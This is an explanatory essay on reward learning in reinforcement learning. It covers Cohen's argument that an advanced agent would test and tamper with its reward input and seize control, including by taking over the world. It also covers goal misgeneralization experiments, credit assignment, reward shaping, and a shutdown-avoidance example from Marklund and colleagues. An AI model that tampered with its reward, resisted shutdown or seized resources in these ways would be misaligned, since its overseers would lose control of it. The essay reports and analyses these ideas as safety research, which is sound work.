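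Cohen explains the argument step by step in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which is always a correct measure of how good the world is. A camera films the display, software reads the digits, and the computer passes the result to the agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards fit at least two hypotheses:

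- the distal hypothesis, that reward equals the number on the box;
- the proximal hypothesis, that reward equals the number the camera sees.

Similar hypotheses can be formed about the software's output and the signal in the wire. To test the original two hypotheses, the agent could hold a piece of paper marked "0.9" in front of the camera while the box displays 0.4. A reward of 0.9 would refute the distal hypothesis.

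The argument relies on six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it recognises the value of information.
3. It does not start out with an overwhelming bias towards the distal hypothesis.
4. Experiments are cheap relative to what the agent could gain from them.
5. The agent has a rich enough choice of actions that some plan would probably let it take control of its reward, by taking over the world if necessary.
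6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat weaker opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead the agent to run the test. Suppose it assigns the proximal hypothesis probability p, expects N more rewards, and could raise each by g if the hypothesis were true. Testing is then worth up to p × N × g. With p = 0.1, N = 1,000 and g = 0.5, the maximum is 50, which would justify giving up a few rewards to run an experiment. Cohen gives a contrasting case in which one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and only the next five rewards matter. Testing would then be worth about five billionths at most.

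Under the last two assumptions, the test leads to a conflict between the agent and people. Once the distal hypothesis has failed, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees and keep anyone from interfering. It would always have a use for more resources, since even a very secure camera could be slightly more secure. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

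### Objections to the argument

Cohen accepts that Assumption 3 fails for some agents. For a chess program, "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a hypothesis involving the Earth, a computer and a way of interfering with it. But an agent that does practical work in the world already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers, so the proximal hypothesis would add little complexity. On this view, the number of nodes between the world and the reward matters less than whether the agent has to model those nodes for other reasons.

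Designers might press a button to mark rewards from a covered camera as false, so that the agent learns not to count them. Cohen replies that a slightly more complicated proximal hypothesis would still fit the data: "reward equals what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button". He leaves open whether enough such changes could make the proximal hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and would like researchers to find out.

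Short time horizons weaken assumption 4. If an agent values only its next few rewards, an experiment uses up much of the time it cares about. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't behave as he describes. But he warns that an agent valuing one hour of reward might find a way to break the clock that ends the hour.

Cohen argues that an agent couldn't simply rewrite its own memory instead of taking over the world, because people would then shut it down unless it prevented them. He also doubts that other advanced AI systems could stand guard, since the agent could offer to secure maximum reward for them too, and they would have no reason to refuse. This second argument assumes that the guards also pursue reward.

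A more basic objection is that an agent may never treat reward as evidence about its goal, much as people seldom pursue genetic fitness. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and selects only on what actually happens, whereas a training algorithm can use a learned model of the world to test a policy in imagined situations. For example, people have not had time to evolve to take advantage of sperm banks, but an algorithm with a good model could train a policy for a world that has them.

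He also describes an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it must learn what counts as success in each new game from some observation, such as the score, and it could interfere with that observation. He expects agents to be less capable if they settle on one hypothesis without testing it, as in goal misgeneralization.

This reply is strongest for agents that must learn new tasks from feedback after deployment. It doesn't apply to a maze-running network with frozen parameters that never observes a reward. Even the game-playing agent could use the score as information without valuing it. If it wanted to win by the rules, it could learn them from the score and ignore any score it had faked. The argument therefore depends on an assumption about what the agent values, and whether trained agents want reward is a separate dispute.

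The final step, from a wrong goal to disaster, does not require the goal to be reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an agent that optimises a fixed proxy for what its designers want, where the proxy depends only on outcomes and carries no extra information about the agent's environment. It argues that when a highly capable agent pursues such a proxy, the result tends to be catastrophe. A sufficiently capable key-gatherer would be such an agent.

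### Correlates that are not on the path

A correlate off the causal path is in one respect easier to rule out, because influencing it does not affect the reward. Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether standard algorithms learn this. The law concerns decision-makers who try to influence a variable that correlates with their objective but does not reliably cause it.

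Ashton's example is a dog that wants a walk in Scotland. Air pressure affects both the barometer in the house and the weather during the walk:

barometer reading ← air pressure → weather

The dog can wait, leave with or without a coat, or press a button that sets the barometer to "high". Leaving without a coat earns 8 in sunshine and −8 in rain. Leaving with a coat earns −8 in sunshine and 4 in rain. Waiting and pressing the button each earn −1.

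In the first experiment, the pressure is high or low with equal probability at each step, and the barometer is right 90% of the time. High pressure brings sun with probability 0.9 and low pressure with probability 0.1. After a genuine high reading, the chance of sun is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so leaving without a coat is worth 5.12 on average. After a button press, the chance is 0.5, so leaving without a coat is worth 0 on average. The best strategy is to wait for a genuine high reading.

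Ashton trained two algorithms ten times each with the pressure hidden. A2C, which learns from its current policy, found the best strategy in all ten runs and earned 4.15 on average. DQN, which learns the value of each action from a memory of past steps, pressed the button whenever the reading was low in all ten runs and earned 2.05. When the dog could see the pressure, DQN found the best strategy every time. In a second experiment, where the pressure tended to persist from one step to the next, all ten DQN runs again learned to press the button and all ten A2C runs again found the best strategy.

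This result is surprising because both algorithms learned by acting. In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue that learning from one's own actions should prevent such confusion. In their example, an injury affects both whether a hockey player shoots and whether the shot scores. A coach who cannot see the injury may misjudge the value of shooting, but the player knows about it and can allow for it. An agent that learns online is like the player because it has access to the causes of its own actions. Schulte and Poupart extend this reasoning to agents that learn from a stored memory of their own experience, as DQN does.

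The difference probably lies in what the agent can remember. Schulte and Poupart allow decisions to depend on the agent's beliefs about whatever it cannot observe. Ashton's networks received only the current situation, so a high reading looked the same whether or not the dog had just pressed the button. Ashton suggests that DQN's replay memory therefore mixed genuine readings with forced ones. If a learner gives every high reading the same value and judges each action by the state it leads to, it must prefer pressing to waiting. Both actions subtract 1 from the reward, but pressing always leads to a high reading, while waiting does so only half the time. A2C's networks had no memory either, yet they succeeded. Ashton's explanation, that A2C learns only from the policy in use, is also a hypothesis.

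An observer might infer that the dog values high readings, but DQN had only misjudged the reward from the walk.

Acting online can remove this kind of confusion only if the agent has an action that changes the correlate separately from the reward, and can remember taking it. The dog's button allows this, but no action in keys and chests changes the key icons without changing the keys. Acting also does less to rule out proxies that lie on the causal path to the reward. In the training mazes, picking up an extra key tends to raise the reward, so an agent that experimented with keys would find more reason to collect them.

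### When the goals diverge in 1% of episodes

Most training only weakly distinguishes the intended goal from a proxy. Suppose a successful episode earns 1 and a failure earns 0, and a policy pursuing the proxy succeeds in 99% of episodes. Its average return is 0.99, while a policy pursuing the intended goal earns 1. If training stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may stop at either policy. If deployment consisted entirely of situations where the two goals require different actions, the proxy policy would earn 0.

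Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let α be the share of distinguishing situations in training, and suppose training can stop once a policy's average return is within ε of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, at least one policy that meets this threshold will pursue the proxy in deployment at the expense of the intended goal. The theorem does not establish whether training would find such a policy, which depends on which policies are easier to learn.

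When episodes that distinguish the goals are rare, the training signal is also intermittent. If the algorithm updates the policy after every 256 episodes and 1% of episodes distinguish the goals, about 8% of updates will include no such episode. If only 0.01% of episodes do, about 97% of updates will include none.

For a node on the causal path, α is roughly how often the path fails between that node and the intended goal. Suppose each link fails independently in 1% of episodes. A node one link upstream of the goal then diverges from it in 1% of episodes, while a node four links upstream diverges in 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. Training data therefore provide the least evidence for distinguishing the goal from its nearest neighbours. The number of links between a node and the goal matters here only because each link can fail. If the links never failed, a distant node would be as hard to rule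 out as a near one.

### Seeking out the rare cases

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose having an adversary choose the training situations. The adversary looks for layouts with high regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible return. For a policy π and a layout θ, the regret is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose worst-case regret is smallest. In the 1% example, the proxy policy's average regret is only 0.01, but an adversary can choose nothing but distinguishing layouts and raise it to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the best worst case is also within ε of optimal in deployment, whatever the mix of layouts. In the basic case, where the policy can see the whole layout, a perfect policy has no regret anywhere, so a policy close to the best worst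 case has little regret anywhere either.

The experiments tested the idea in three kinds of maze. In the first, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. The third had keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary layouts, and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing layouts. The share of distinguishing layouts ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% included for comparison.

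Under standard training, which draws layouts at random from a fixed mix, agents in the corner and keys-and-chests mazes showed goal misgeneralization until about 10% of layouts were distinguishing. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough to prevent it. The corner and the dish are both off the causal path, yet their thresholds differ by a factor of ten. The keys are on the path, but their threshold was similar to the corner's. A proxy's position alone evidently doesn't determine the threshold, though the tasks differ in many other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of position.

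Adversarial training usually did better. In the corner maze, every version prevented misgeneralization when 1% of layouts were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. The strongest version made new layouts by editing existing ones and calculated the best possible return exactly. It was robust in all three mazes at every share tested above zero.

Designers seldom know the best possible return, so a more realistic version instead used the highest return the agent had achieved on a layout. In keys and chests, the layout-editing adversary with this estimate did worse than standard training. An agent seldom reaches a high return by chance where chests are scarce, so its best result so far can be well below what is possible, and the adversary then underestimates the agent's regret. This problem may be more common on longer paths, since an agent must complete more steps before it discovers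 a higher return, though the experiments did not vary path length.

Adversaries can also fail to find distinguishing layouts. A method that only replays layouts from the original mix cannot find distinguishing layouts if the mix contains none. Editing layouts helped in that case, but only if the edits could turn an ordinary layout into a distinguishing one.

The theory also assumes that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing layouts, so it applies only to the upstream side of the problem. In some layouts, a bug might let the agent set the flag without opening a chest. An adversary that measured regret by recorded reward would then assign high regret to an agent that still opened chests, and would train it to use the bug.

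### Showing the agent its reward

Agents in most maze experiments never see their reward, so it is unclear what they would do if they could. In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, Hubinger (2019) proposes training an agent whose observations include its reward from the previous step. The displayed reward is then altered at test time to measure whether the agent keeps pursuing the original reward or switches to the displayed one. The agent needs some form of memory to track rewards over several steps.

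In keys and chests, for example, the displayed value could rise whenever a chest opens during training, and whenever the agent picks up a key during the test. If the agent keeps opening chests in the test, or does badly at both opening chests and collecting keys, Hubinger would call its goal "internalised", meaning that training has built the goal into its parameters. If it stops opening chests and succeeds at collecting keys, he would conclude that it has learned to get its goal from the display.

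Hubinger proposes two comparison conditions. In one, the agent would never see a reward, which would show how the altered mazes affect behaviour without a display. In the other, the agent would see the reward for each available action before choosing. It could succeed in training by picking the action with the highest number, so it would have less need to learn about chests. Adding noise to the display, or showing a scrambled function of the reward instead, would test how much the agent's reliance on the display depends on how easy it is to read.

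The test is relevant to Cohen's argument because an agent that ignored the display would not be treating reward as evidence about its goal. An agent that followed the display would be harder to interpret, because it might value a high number for its own sake or treat the number as information about which objects the designers want it to collect. A further test could add a tile that changes only the display. An agent that went to that tile repeatedly would probably be pursuing the number, although it might not understand what the tile does.

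A web search turned up no published run of Hubinger's test, though someone may have run a version of it under another name.

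## How learning gives value to intermediate steps

In the keys-and-chests environment, picking up a key earns no reward, so an agent that learns only from reward must connect the key with a chest that opens many moves later. Working out which earlier actions or states contributed to a later reward is called credit assignment. Temporal-difference learning and policy gradients assign credit in different ways, and delay affects them differently.

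### Value spreading back from the reward

Temporal-difference (TD) learning builds up a value function V by adjusting, after every move, its estimate for the state the agent has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here s′ is the state the agent reached, r is the reward it received on the way, γ is the discount factor, and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1, which sets how far each update moves the estimate. The quantity in brackets is the TD error, which is positive when a move turns out better than the old estimate.

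Suppose an agent always walks along a corridor from square 1 to square 5. It picks up a key on reaching square 2. Its move out of square 5 opens a chest, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All estimates start at 0, and γ = 0.9. Because α = 1, each update replaces the old estimate completely.

In the first episode, the moves out of squares 1 to 4 don't change any estimates, because each earns no reward and leads to a square whose estimate is still 0. The last move earns 1, so V(5) becomes 1. In the second episode, the move out of square 4 leads to a square whose estimate is 1, so V(4) becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. V(3) doesn't change until the third episode, because the agent left square 3 before V(4) had changed.

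| After episode | V(1) | V(2), key | V(3) | V(4) | V(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

After that, the estimates stop changing. A square k moves before the last one has a value of 0.9ᵏ, so the square with the key, three moves before the last, has a value of 0.729 even though the agent never received a reward there.

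A learning rate of 1 works only because nothing in this corridor is random. Where outcomes vary, the algorithm has to average over episodes, which requires a smaller α. With α = 0.5, V(1) still first changes in the fifth episode, but by only 0.02, compared with a final value of 0.66. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove that, in general, when rewards are undiscounted, the first correction to a step i places before the last is αⁱ⁺¹ times the reward. They conclude that the number of updates TD learning needs grows exponentially with the delay.

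That conclusion depends on how much the agent's route varies. In the corridor, later corrections soon make up for the tiny first one. V(1) reaches half its final value after nine episodes and 99% of it after twenty, and the number of episodes needed grows roughly in proportion to the corridor's length. Arjona-Medina and colleagues consider agents whose routes vary, through chance or exploration, so they may not revisit a given state for a long time.

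A common remedy is the eligibility trace, a fading record of recently visited states that lets one TD error update all of them. A state k steps back receives a share (γλ)ᵏ of the update, where λ sets how fast the record fades, so more recent states still receive larger shares. With λ = 0.9 and no discounting, a state 20 steps back receives about 12% of the update and a state 50 steps back about 0.5%.

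Once learning has settled, a step's value depends on how long the reward takes to arrive and how reliably it follows. If a key leads to a chest 12 moves later with probability 0.9, and γ = 0.99, the key is worth 0.9 × 0.99¹² ≈ 0.80. Adding steps of game code that take no game time and never fail would not change this value, so the number of nodes on the causal path has no effect of its own here.

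### Credit from whole-episode returns

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The simplest version waits until the episode ends, adds up the return G, and changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α × G × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make action aₜ more probable in state sₜ. The update multiplies this term by the same G for every action in the episode. If an agent bumps into a wall, picks up a key, wanders about and opens a chest, the update reinforces bumping into the wall with the same weight as picking up the key.

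Useful actions can be identified only by averaging over many episodes. Episodes with a key tend to have higher returns, while bumps into walls occur in good and bad episodes alike. Most implementations subtract a baseline, such as the average return, from G. With a baseline of 0.6, an episode that earns 1 gives each of its actions a weight of +0.4, and an episode that earns nothing gives each a weight of −0.6, even if the agent picked up a key on the way. Subtracting the baseline reduces noise in the updates without changing their average, but all the actions in an episode still get the same weight. Some methods for delayed rewards likewise divide the return equally among the steps, as *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) notes.

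The amount of noise in a whole-episode return depends on what else happens in the episode. Suppose that picking up a key raises the return by 1 on average, that half of all episodes include it, and that m unrelated events each add random variation with a variance of 1. After n episodes, the difference between the average returns with and without the key has a standard error of 2√(m/n). For the key's effect to be twice the standard error, n must be 16m, which means 160 episodes with 10 unrelated events and 1,600 with 100. An uneventful wait adds nothing to m, so without discounting, it doesn't increase the number of episodes needed to learn from whole-episode returns, whereas one-step TD learning has to pass credit back through the wait one step at a time.

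Arjona-Medina and colleagues illustrate the problem with someone who repairs pocket watches and wants to know whether a particular brand is worth repairing. The sale price is known, but delivery costs vary for reasons unrelated to the brand, such as the weather, which makes it harder to tell. They also prove that one random reward at the end of an episode can add noise to the estimates for many earlier states, and that the number of affected states can grow exponentially with the delay.

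### Two kinds of delay

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two reasons why a reward may come late. The first is that success requires further actions, as when an agent must fetch a key and then take it to a door. This kind of delay adds causal steps that the agent itself must bring about. The second is that the outcome is already settled but the reward has yet to arrive. This delay adds only time, and what the agent does in the meantime matters little.

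The first kind creates an extra difficulty, because the agent has to succeed by chance before there is any credit to assign. If an untrained agent completes each stage of a task with probability 0.1, it completes two stages in one episode out of 100 and four stages in one out of 10,000. A longer causal path may therefore slow learning even if the algorithm handles delay perfectly. The survey treats this as an exploration problem, separate from credit assignment, and says that experiments often fail to distinguish the two. It also says that it is still an open question how many successes a credit-assignment method needs before it starts to improve the policy.

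The second kind tests whether an algorithm can ignore irrelevant actions. Early in training, an agent may pick up a key, make hundreds of aimless moves and then reach the goal by chance. A method that gives more credit to recent actions will credit those moves more than picking up the key. Further experience can correct the mistake, but at first the steps nearest the reward gain the most value.

### Credit goes to the uncertain step

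Many current agents combine the two approaches. A value function supplies the baseline for a policy gradient, and the algorithm scores each action by its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The TD error gives a noisy estimate of the advantage.

A TD error can reinforce an intermediate step before any reward arrives. Suppose a maze has one chest worth 1, and the estimated value rises from 0.2 to 0.9 when the agent takes a key. Ignoring discounting, the TD error is 0.7 for taking the key and only 0.1 for opening the chest. In a maze with many keys and few chests, taking a key might raise the estimate only from 0.25 to 0.3. The TD errors would then be 0.05 for taking the key and 0.7 for opening the chest, so opening the chest would get most of the credit.

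The causal path is the same in both mazes, but a different step remains uncertain in each. Since keys are the scarce item in the training mazes of keys and chests, this reasoning suggests that much of the learning signal falls on picking up keys. That would fit with the over-collecting of keys described in the next section. This is an inference from how the algorithm works, and the sizes of the errors would depend on the maze and on how well the agent already plays.

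RUDDER applies this idea by training a network with memory to predict the episode's return from everything that has happened so far. At each step, it gives the agent the change in that prediction as its reward. For a task that ends in success or failure, the ideal reward is the change in the probability of success. In the first maze above, the agent would receive 0.2 at the start, 0.7 for the key and 0.1 for the chest, which add up to the original 1. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that spreading an episode's reward over its steps in this way doesn't change which policies are best. With perfect predictions, the expected future reward is always zero, so rewards are no longer delayed.

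*RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards* compares its method, RUDDER, with others on three small tasks. In one, the agent makes 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two affect its reward. Moving up and then right gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other opening gives 50 immediately and nothing more. RUDDER learned the better opening significantly faster than the TD methods, and its lead appeared to grow exponentially with the delay. The benefit was smaller on 52 Atari video games, where RUDDER learned faster on average in 32 games and a standard policy-gradient method in 20. RUDDER's gains were clearest in games with long delays, such as Bowling. Faulty predictions can create spurious rewards, a weakness the paper acknowledges.

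### From a high value to a terminal goal

The 0.729 value of the key's square in the corridor is a prediction of reward. If the chest stops giving reward while learning continues, again with α = 1, V(5) falls to 0 in the first unrewarded episode, V(4) in the second and V(3) in the third. The key's square stays at 0.729 through those three episodes and falls to 0 in the fourth. A terminal goal of collecting keys would not fade in this way.

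A high value estimate can nevertheless come to work like a terminal goal, or turn into one, in at least three ways.

An agent can plan towards value estimates by looking a few moves ahead and choosing the plan that ends in the state with the highest estimated value. If a chest is too far away for the search to reach, the agent will plan to get the key that opens it. This does no harm while the estimates are accurate, because the estimated value of a fifth key will be zero when only one chest remains. But if the agent learned its estimates in mazes full of chests, it may value every extra key about the same. Until further learning corrected those estimates, the agent would competently plan to collect useless keys, and would look just like one that wanted keys for their own sake.

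Some methods also reuse the estimates as rewards. The survey describes one that learns which earlier states predict a later reward, then gives the agent a "synthetic" reward whenever it reaches such a state. This can speed up learning, but its safety depends on whether the agent can collect these rewards repeatedly. Suppose the agent in the corridor received the value of its current square as a reward at each step and could stand still. Waiting on square 5 forever would earn a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Opening the chest gives a reward of only 1 and ends the episode, so the agent would do best to wait beside the chest and never open it.

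The third is habit. Training strengthens a policy's tendency to approach keys because the agent tended to reach chests afterwards, but the policy need not record that reason. Once the parameters are frozen, the tendency persists in mazes without chests. The survey makes a similar point about value functions in deep reinforcement learning. Picking up a key is pointless if the policy no longer goes on to open the door, but the estimated value of picking it up generally stays the same until someone retrains the network. Such a habit amounts to a behavioural goal of collecting keys.

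### When a reward function treats means as ends

The danger of paying for value has a precise analysis. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study reward functions that mix up people's terminal goals with their instrumental ones. Let r be the true reward, which expresses only the terminal goals, and let V\* be the value function of the best policy under r. A proxy reward r̂ conflates reward and value if

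c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V\*

for some c > 0, some k, and some β greater than 0 and at most 1. The constants c and k only rescale and shift the proxy, which doesn't affect which policies it favours. The degree of conflation, β, is the weight on value. If β is close to 0, the proxy is almost the true reward. If β is 1, it rewards states purely for their value.

Their main example has three states and runs forever, and the person wants the highest average reward per step. In the "common state", which gives a reward of 0, the agent can try to move on, but each attempt succeeds only with a small probability ε. Success takes the agent to the "instrumental goal", which gives a reward of −1 and where the agent can either stay or move on. Moving on leads to the "terminal goal", which gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state.

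With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 15 steps in the common state and one in each of the others. Its average reward is (20 − 1)/17 ≈ 1.12, the best possible. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal averages −1, the worst possible. The table sets the value of the common state to 0 for convenience.

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward at β = 0.15 |
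|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.8 | 1.7 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.9 | 19.8 |

The instrumental goal is unpleasant in itself but has a high value, because the terminal goal is one move away. A 15% weight on value makes its proxy reward positive. Staying there then earns 1.67 per step in proxy reward, compared with 1.26 for going round the circuit, so an agent that maximises the proxy stays and earns the worst possible true reward. With these numbers, the agent switches to staying at β ≈ 0.13. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/100, it switches at β ≈ 0.011.

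Marklund and colleagues' first theorem generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, a large enough M and a small enough ε guarantee that every policy that is optimal for the proxy averages −1 in true reward. The proof, in the paper's extended version (2025), shows that ε < β/3 and M > 9/β² are sufficient, so for β = 0.1, ε below 1/30 and M above 900 are enough. The switch can occur under much milder conditions, as the figures above show.

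The other two theorems show how such a proxy could arise. In a common method of reward learning, people choose between pairs of short clips of behaviour, and an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices. The algorithm assumes that people compare only the rewards within the clips. But if one clip ends with the agent taking a key and another ends in an empty corridor, people will probably prefer the first because of what the key makes possible. Marklund and colleagues model people who add the value of a clip's final state to the rewards within it. They prove that the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1), if data is unlimited, each comparison is between two single moves from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states.

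According to the third theorem, maximising a reward learned this way in the three-state example produces the worst outcome whenever M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). For ε = 1/15, this happens for any M above about 1.08. From longer clips, the algorithm would learn a mixture of reward and value instead, because longer clips contain more actual reward.

Two features make the example so sensitive to conflation:

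- some states offer high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often;
- other states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but they pay well below the average reward.

Keys and chests can have both features if the agent can wait. Each chest opens only once, but an agent can keep holding a key until the episode ends. If a proxy rewarded every step spent holding a key, the agent could therefore learn to leave the chests shut.

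Something similar seems to have happened in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must climb a ladder to get a key. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, which Marklund and colleagues discuss, the agent learned from a reward function fitted to human feedback. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can reach the final goal only once, but it can stand at the top of the ladder indefinitely. In a video of the game, the learned reward is high as the agent climbs, and the agent then stays on the top rung.

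Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its learned reward is higher for sessions in which a patient briefly resists a compulsion, which is a real step towards recovery. A cured patient has no more sessions, so the system could earn more reward by repeating these exercises than by curing the patient. They suggest that a system meant to shut down might similarly earn reward for each step towards shutting down, and keep running to take more of them.

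These theorems concern policies that maximise a faulty reward function, so they do not show that an agent trained on the correct reward will come to treat means as ends. In the three-state example, correct training would penalise an agent by 1 for each step it stayed at the instrumental goal. A policy that itself conflated means and ends could survive training only if the training situations seldom exposed the mistake. The first theorem also covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for most real reward functions. The ladder fits their explanation, but nobody has measured a β for it.

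### Rewarding steps without changing the best policy

An agent can gain by waiting at the instrumental goal because the proxy rewards it for being in a valuable state. Rewarding changes in value instead removes this gain. Marklund and colleagues cite Knox and colleagues (2024), who note that the best policies stay the same if the reward is each action's advantage under the best policy. In the three-state example, staying at the instrumental goal has an advantage of −1 − 1.12 = −2.12, so each step of waiting would give the agent a reward of −2.12. Knox and colleagues also found that agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

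A more general version of the idea dates from 1999. Adding rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning is known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give a form of shaping that never changes which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′ the amount

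F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of T moves, the intermediate terms cancel, and the discounted total of these additions is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, the shaping terms in the return sum to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping then adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

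Suppose γ = 0.9 and the potential is 0.5 while the agent holds a key and 0 otherwise. Taking a key adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the reward. Each further step with the key adds 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05, and using the key adds −0.5. If the agent uses the key on its next move, the discounted total of these additions is 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0. If it holds the key forever, the discounted penalties add up to −0.45, and the total is again 0. The agent is rewarded as soon as it takes the key, but taking keys does not by itself increase its total discounted reward.

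Ordinary intermediate rewards lack this guarantee because nothing cancels them. A reward of 0.5 for every step holding a key would be worth 5 to an agent that held one forever, while the chest is worth 1. Even a bonus collected only once per key may change the best policy. With a bonus of 0.45 per key, an agent with little time left would do better to take three keys, for 1.35, than to open one chest.

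Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that were not based on a potential. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for steering a simulated bicycle closer to its destination, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward indefinitely. A potential based on distance would have penalized it for the part of each circle that led away from the destination. Ng and colleagues also prove that potential-based additions are the only ones that are safe in every environment. A designer who knows the environment may have more options, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the full set of changes that preserve the best policies of a given task.

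Less carefully designed rewards can still work well if the agent cannot collect them repeatedly. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) analyses "one-way" subgoals, which an agent can reach at most once per episode. In a small grid where the goal is eight moves away, planning by repeated value updates needs eight rounds to find a successful policy if only the goal gives a reward, but three if two one-way subgoals on the route also give rewards. When there are several routes, the policy found with subgoal rewards may no longer take the shortest one.

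They also trained agents on a small version of Pacman, with a reward of 10 for winning and −10 for losing. After 1,000 episodes, the agent won 0.6% of its games with no other reward and 78% with an extra reward of 1 for each food pellet, which it could eat only once. Adding a reward of 1 for surviving each step lowered the win rate to 2.5%. The agent concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of finishing the food.

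Potential-based shaping still leaves the original delayed reward in place. In Arjona-Medina and colleagues' task with two decisive opening moves, agents using it learned far more slowly than agents using RUDDER. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler shaping rewards that lack the guarantee.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for several algorithms that estimate the value of actions, adding potential-based rewards leads to the same updates throughout training as starting from estimates that already include the potential. This shaping therefore gives the learner an initial forecast that keys are useful, which experience can later revise. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed only to leave the best policies unchanged. Training usually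 stops at a policy that is good but not the best, and shaping could still affect whether that policy pursues keys or chests when collecting more keys doesn't help open chests.

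## Maze and gridworld experiments on which proxy is learned

Which proxy an agent will learn cannot be predicted from theory alone. Researchers have studied this by training agents in simple games where two goals lead to the same behavior, then testing them where the goals lead to different behavior.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which also ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, but generally ignored the coin.

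An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it fairly often by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the original experiment and then made the coin invisible. Their agents earned almost exactly the same reward as before.

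In CoinRun, even a little variation in the coin's position during training helps agents find it in new positions. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often, and randomizing a larger share of levels reduced misses further. Shah and colleagues instead placed the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, and their agents could then find it anywhere in a level.

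Two proxies could explain the original failure. "Move right" is at the start of the causal path to reward, because in training moving right brings the agent to the coin. "Be at the end wall" is on a side branch, because the agent's position determines both whether it is at the wall and whether it touches the coin, but only touching the coin leads to reward.

Langosco and colleagues found both proxies in the same network, one in its policy and the other in its value function (the "critic"). Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and went through and kept moving right every time, even though the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall.

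This mismatch is possible because the actor doesn't use the critic's value estimates when it chooses a move. In the training levels, the coin was always at the wall and reaching it ended the episode, so no agent ever lost reward by running past it. The same reward trained the actor to move in one direction and the critic to value a place, so no single causal distance between goal and reward describes the whole network.

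In another of their experiments, a mouse searched a maze for cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When the cheese moved, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. The corner is on a side branch, like the end wall in CoinRun. Slightly varying the cheese's position during training helped less here. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. This may be because a mouse heading for the corner still ends up near cheese that is only a few squares away, so it loses little reward when the region is small.

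### Keys and chests

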